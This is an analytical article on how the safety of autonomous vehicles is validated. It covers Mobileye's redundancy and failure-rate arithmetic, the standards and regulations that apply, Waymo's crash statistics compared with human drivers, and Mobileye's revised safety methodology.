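RSS can work only with what the sensors report. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish safety-critical misses, in which the sensing system reports a dangerous situation as safe, from safety-critical ghosts, in which it reports a safe situation as dangerous. A ghost can make a car brake hard at speed for no reason, and the car may then be hit from behind. Most smaller errors affect only comfort, but an error that is small in percentage terms can still matter. An error of five metres at a distance of 150 metres is only about 3%, but it can make a stationary car on the roadside appear to be in the lane ahead.

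Mobileye again set a target of 10^-9 per hour, this time for sensing mistakes. It estimated that testing this directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year, and more to reach 95% confidence. It proposed instead to build three subsystems on different technologies, test each one separately, and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

Suppose that each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost. The combined system misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If their failures were independent, the chance of this for any given pair would be p². The authors allow for some dependence by making it at most cp², where c measures how far failures coincide. There are three pairs, so the chance of a combined miss is at most 3cp². The same holds for ghosts, and together the two come to at most

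6cp².

If c is 1, this meets the target when p is about 1.3 × 10^-5, or one failure in 77,000 hours, which is the source of the paper's "order of 10^5" hours. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure test requires three times as much, about 230,000 hours without an error for each subsystem. If c is 100, each subsystem needs about 2.3 million hours. A direct test would require three billion. Because the subsystem test is offline, engineers can also replay the same recordings through every new version of the software.

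### Do different sensors fail separately?

All of this depends on c, and shared bad conditions can easily make it large. If every failure happens in the foggiest 1% of hours, c is 100 even if the subsystems fail independently within those hours.

Causes that disable two subsystems outright are worse. If one in a hundred of a subsystem's failures coincides with the same failure in another, then c is about 775 at the value of p given above, and the combined system could miss its target by the same factor. To meet the target, each subsystem would need about 180 million error-free hours, which removes most of the saving in hours.

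The test recordings would probably not reveal shared failures. Even if one failure in a hundred were shared, there is about a five in six chance that 230,000 hours of recordings would contain none. Showing directly that shared failures are as rare as 10^-9 per hour takes three billion hours, the amount of testing the design was meant to avoid. Engineers can do somewhat better by collecting recordings in fog, glare and heavy rain, where failures are more common, but this covers only the conditions they have thought of.

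Software engineers had met this difficulty decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions from one specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the versions were individually very reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

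The experiment is evidence against assuming that versions fail independently, but not against having several versions. Butler and Finelli argued more generally that no experiment can justify the assumption at extremely low failure rates, and that informal arguments are too weak to replace one.

Mobileye had a better argument than the programmers because its subsystems would not receive the same input. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But cameras tend to miss objects in these conditions, whereas lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light, and the voting scheme counts these two kinds of mistake separately. Mobileye added that the car would slow down when fog impaired a sensor, so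 a false alarm would do less harm.

These are good reasons to expect c to be much smaller than for 27 programs with identical inputs, but they do not give it a value. Two sensors can still share a wrong map, or software whose developers never considered an overturned lorry. Koopman told EE Times, in comments quoted in MacSurfer's *Car safety*, that he found it "hard to believe" that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as Mobileye assumed, and that somebody would have to demonstrate it. The calculation shows how much testing Mobileye could avoid if c is small, but the evidence that c is small was mostly an argument from physics.

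### Shashua's fleet calculation of 2020

In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua based a new version of the argument on injuries instead of deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and, he wrote, have about 6 million accidents with injuries. At an average of 10 mph, that is about one every 50,000 hours of driving, which he took as the human mean time between failures (MTBF).

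He then imagined 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day. If their MTBF were ten times the human figure, the fleet would have an accident every day. At 100 times it would have one about every week, and at 1,000 times one every quarter. He conceded that a tenfold improvement would be a huge achievement for society, but said a company could not survive daily accidents, financially or in public opinion. He concluded that the MTBF had to be at least 1,000 times the human figure.

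This is a better defence of the factor of 1,000 than the 2017 comparison with aircraft wings, but it addresses what a large operator can tolerate rather than what makes a car safe enough for the public. A fleet a tenth of the size could have the same number of accidents with a tenth of the improvement. The calculation also leaves out crashes caused by other drivers, which better sensors on the robotaxi would not eliminate.

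Shashua's crash count appears to be wrong. At the 2013 national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, 3.2 trillion miles of driving produce about 6.1 million reported crashes but only about 2.5 million reported injuries. His 6 million therefore matches all reported crashes, including those that only damaged vehicles. His average speed is also low, and the two errors cancel out. At RAND's average speed of 25 mph, the injury rate is one per 52,000 hours, almost exactly his figure.

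A thousandfold improvement on 50,000 hours gives a target of 50 million hours, or 500 million miles at his speed of 10 miles per hour. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would take 150 million hours of driving. The imagined fleet would complete those hours in 300 days, but someone would first have to allow it on the road.

To avoid such a test, Mobileye was now building two complete systems. One car drove with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar, and each had to detect everything that mattered. Most other developers combined all their sensors into a single picture of the surroundings. Shashua compared his approach to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. He published an unedited 40-minute video of the camera-only car driving through Jerusalem. It showed that the car could handle difficult traffic, but it gave almost no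 evidence about failures that occur thousands of hours apart.

According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), separating the two sensing systems reduces the data needed for validation to tens of thousands of hours. The arithmetic supports this if the systems fail independently. Each is then allowed to miss a danger once in about 7,100 hours, and showing that at 95% confidence takes about 21,000 hours. If joint failures are 100 times as likely as they would be under independence (c = 100), it takes about 210,000 hours.

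Two systems that disagree have no majority, however, so the 6cp² bound no longer applies. If the car reacts whenever either system reports a danger, it misses a danger only when both systems do, but it also reacts to every ghost from either system. If it reacts only when both agree, it avoids most ghosts but misses any danger that either system misses. Mobileye describes the benefit in terms of misses, multiplying the two systems' chances of overlooking a critical object. If each system also reported a ghost once in 7,100 hours, and the car reacted to all of them, Shashua's fleet would have about 140 false alarms a day. Many would be harmless at city speeds, but some would make a car brake hard with another close behind.

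## Safety cases, robotaxi fleets and Mobileye's revised position, 2018 to 2026

Standards bodies and regulators came to agree with Mobileye that test miles alone are not enough to prove a car safe, but the main standards and rules do not use its thousandfold target. Meanwhile, Waymo drove enough miles to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. In 2024 Mobileye lowered its target to matching human drivers on average and added a second requirement.

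### Standards and rules

RSS directly influenced IEEE 2846, a standard that an Intel-chaired group began drafting in 2019 and that was published in 2022. Like RSS, it requires developers to state their assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. But it sets no values for these assumptions and doesn't require RSS, so two developers could both comply while their cars keep quite different distances.

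UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020, is consistent with Mobileye's argument about mileage. It requires a safety case and lists what the case must cover, but it sets no mileage or crash rate for passing. Road miles count as one kind of evidence alongside analysis, simulation and track tests. After release, the developer has to keep checking the claims in the case against what happens on the road. The standard has different roots from Mobileye's argument, since engineers had written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants long before 2017.

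The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would not accept from a careful driver or manufacturer. Its indicative target is 10^-7 deaths per hour, which is a hundred times looser than Mobileye's 10^-9 but somewhat stricter than the rate for human drivers in America, about 2.7 × 10^-7. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than that of the average driver. A draft UN regulation that went before governments in 2026 combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring after release. These rules resemble Mobileye's later position, but "unreasonable risk" was already the car industry's term, used in the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 since 2011.

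The United States does not require federal approval before companies release self-driving cars. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that other companies publish very little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

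### What Waymo's fleet has measured

Up to June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash counts come from its reports to NHTSA and include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo compares them with a benchmark for human drivers, based on police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It weights the benchmark towards the districts where its own cars drive most.

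| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

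Chance cannot explain differences this large. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were only three. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found much the same pattern. Injury crashes at junctions were 96% less common than for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and none of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common.

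The benchmark is less certain than these intervals suggest. Waymo raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. San Francisco also strongly affects the total, since it accounts for over half of the expected injury crashes but less than a third of the miles.

In an independent comparison, Teoh and colleagues narrowed 1,692 federal crash records from 2021–2024 to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and found that most crashes did not meet that standard. Of those that did, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes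 was 81% below, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes. They count different crashes in different years. They also calculate the human rate differently. IIHS used the rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to busy districts, where people crash more. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small.

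The IIHS study also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This difference helps explain the crashes that remain. Shashua had said that a maker can promise only that its cars will never cause a crash, and the figures are roughly what one would expect from a careful car among ordinary drivers. However, they do not rule out that some of the robotaxis braked for no good reason.

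Critics also object that Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even if the vehicle contributed to them. Waymo excludes these crashes because police records leave out such vehicles too. Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, though it does not show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

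The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them is reasonable when asking whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads, but it sets a lower standard than Britain's careful and competent driver. Impact NYC, a campaign group, instead compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes, but Miller (2026) rejected the claim.

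### The death rate

The data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The fleet has driven almost the 275 million miles that the zero-failure test requires. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over that distance would involve about three deaths. The test allows no deaths, but a count that ignores fault must include one from January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical test of fatal crashes and does not report them separately.

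Koopman made this objection when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. He wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that, at that rate, the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. That estimate is now out of date because the fleet has grown. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone.

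If Waymo's cars really are 80% less deadly than human drivers, they would need about 580 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are less deadly at all. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. The national death rate is only a rough benchmark for city streets, and a smaller improvement would take far longer to detect.

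Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

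### Proof before release and measurement after it

Waymo uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether each new software version is safe enough to release. The crash record later shows whether such decisions have been sound. Strigini drew the same distinction in his December 2025 reply to Derek Jones.

In 2020, Shashua imagined a fleet of 100,000 cars driving five hours a day. It would cover 182.5 million hours a year and reach Mobileye's 10^9 hours in about five and a half years. Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10^-9 per hour would take over 16 years, even with no deaths. A large operator could therefore collect after release the driving data that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had called unrealistic to collect before release.

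The public would bear the risk in the meantime. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, at RAND's death rate and speed they would be involved in about 50 deaths a year, or 270 over the billion hours. If they met Mobileye's target, there would be one death over the same billion hours. The operator would probably learn within weeks that it had missed the target, but only because people had died. Strigini noted that another RAND report favoured early adoption because it could bring much safer roads sooner. He added that this raises an ethical question about shifting risk between present and future road users.

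A fleet's record also mixes many software versions. Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles because splitting them would weaken the statistics, so the total is only indirect, though still useful, evidence about next month's software. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the figure was 82% after the mileage grew 38-fold. Waymo's release process has apparently kept working as the software changed, though one bad update could still change that.

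### Mobileye's two requirements

In November 2024 Mobileye changed its standard for how safe a self-driving car must be. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements. First, the car's mean time between failures (MTBF) must be at least as good as that of human drivers. Second, the car must pose no unreasonable risk, and its maker must be open about which risks it considers reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that matching the human average is not enough because human statistics include drunk and careless drivers, and because society also expects each driver to take care. They and three Mobileye colleagues set out the details in a 17-page paper.

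*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which Mobileye employees co-wrote, set a goal of one collision per million or ten million hours. It cited the German transport ministry's position that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. It calculated from German motorway data that the perception error rate had to stay below 10^-5 for the car to reach a million hours between collisions.

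Dropping the factor of 1,000 makes the first requirement much easier to test. Using Shashua's figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours, showing parity at 95% confidence takes 150,000 hours without an injury accident. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars could drive that in two months. Showing parity on deaths still takes hundreds of millions of miles.

But parity would not be enough by Shashua's 2020 argument. A fleet of 100,000 cars with the human MTBF would have ten injury accidents a day, and he had said no company could survive even one. The positions are compatible if parity is the minimum for public roads and the factor of 1,000 is a commercial goal. This reading is consistent with Mobileye's methodology page, where the company calls human-level MTBF a starting point for regulators and says it wants its own perception MTBF to be as high as possible.

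### Removing unreasonable risk

Shashua explained the second requirement at the CES trade show in January 2025. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that he separated reproducible errors from "black swans", rare failures that engineers can neither predict nor easily repeat. A reproducible error can be an unreasonable risk, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road, or a reasonable one, such as failing to cope with two flat tyres at once. Engineers must find and remove the unreasonable risks using ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Mobileye relies on redundancy to deal with black swans.

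Mobileye's 2017 design took a majority vote among three subsystems. A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question, but three subsystems can produce three different estimates of where a lane is. In slides for investors, Mobileye therefore proposed a Primary system that predicts the lane, a Guardian that checks the prediction, and a Fallback whose prediction is used if the Guardian rejects the Primary's. As with the majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail.

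If each system fails once per 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the combination fails at most once in 33 million hours. But if one in a hundred of the Primary's failures also caused the Guardian to fail, the combination would fail about once in a million hours. The 2017 paper included a factor for such dependence, but the theorem on the slides assumes independence.

Mobileye's goal for the driving policy is zero failures, or an infinite MTBF. It argues that perception has a right answer, since a car is either there or not, while two sensible people can disagree about whether to give way at a junction. More caution isn't always better. On a street lined with parked cars, the safest speed would be slow enough to stop for a child on a fast electric bike, but nobody drives like that. Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much caution to require by setting the assumptions in RSS.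 It then counts a crash as a policy failure only if the car broke the resulting rules.

Mobileye can therefore reach its goal of zero crashes counted against the driving policy largely by definition. If the car in front brakes harder than RSS assumes and the Mobileye car hits it, the crash does not count. The goal is useful for engineers checking software against a rule, but it does not show how often the car will crash.

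The idea that an average can hide intolerable failures has better support. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts. The Bloomberg feature also criticised self-driving cars for mistakes people would not make, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. That figure addresses Mobileye's first requirement, which concerns the average, but the floodwater complaint falls under the second.

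### Rare cases and the limits of more data

Mobileye's *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, May 2026) argues that a high mean time between failures (MTBF) is "necessary, but it is not sufficient". It gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing traffic, and argues that a car could hit such a rider every time and still have an acceptable MTBF.

Suppose a car meets a fallen rider once in ten million hours of driving and always hits the rider. This adds only 0.5% to an injury rate of one per 50,000 hours, and a test of 150,000 hours has only a 1.5% chance of including such an encounter. Shashua's fleet of 100,000 cars would hit about 18 riders a year. No regulator would accept that from a maker who knew about the fault, however low the car's overall injury rate was.

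Mobileye's solution is to train for the worst scenario instead of the average one. An AI agent, Meteor, examines a failure and proposes a cause in words, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar cases, or generates video of them, and checks whether the system does unusually badly on the whole group. If it does, those cases go into training. In 2017 the company objected that developers overfit to fixed lists of scenarios. Generating many variations reduces that danger, but the method finds only failures that the agent can describe, and the essay gives no figures for how many failures the method has removed.

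A companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), explains why Mobileye does not just collect more driving data. If error falls in proportion to T^(−α), where T is the number of training examples and α is 0.1, then cutting error a hundredfold, from 10^-2 to 10^-4, takes 10^20 times as much data. The essay attributes exponents this small to the Chinchilla study of language models, but that study fitted exponents of about 0.3. At 0.3, the same improvement takes about five million times as much data, which is still impractical for a company that already has millions of hours of it.

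The essay also gives a mathematical reason. A situation with probability p appears about pT times in T training examples, and what the network learns about it grows in proportion. Ordinary driving adds noise, because a driver can often do several sensible things and the recording contains only one. This noise grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions, so the useful signal exceeds it only when T is at least about 1/(dp²). A situation ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove this for a simple artificial network and only conjecture that real ones do worse. The argument supports searching for rare failures deliberately, but it does not show that Meteor finds enough of them.

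### Mobileye's own record

Mobileye intends to run its 2027 robotaxi service alongside the programmes that carmakers and transport companies operate with its system, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. It has published its safety method, its targets and videos of its cars in traffic, but no record of driverless miles and crashes comparable to Waymo's. Waymo's results cannot substitute for that record, because the two companies use different software and sensing designs. If Mobileye began with 100 cars driving five hours a day at 25 mph, passing RAND's zero-failure tests would take about ten months without a reported injury and about 60 years without a death.
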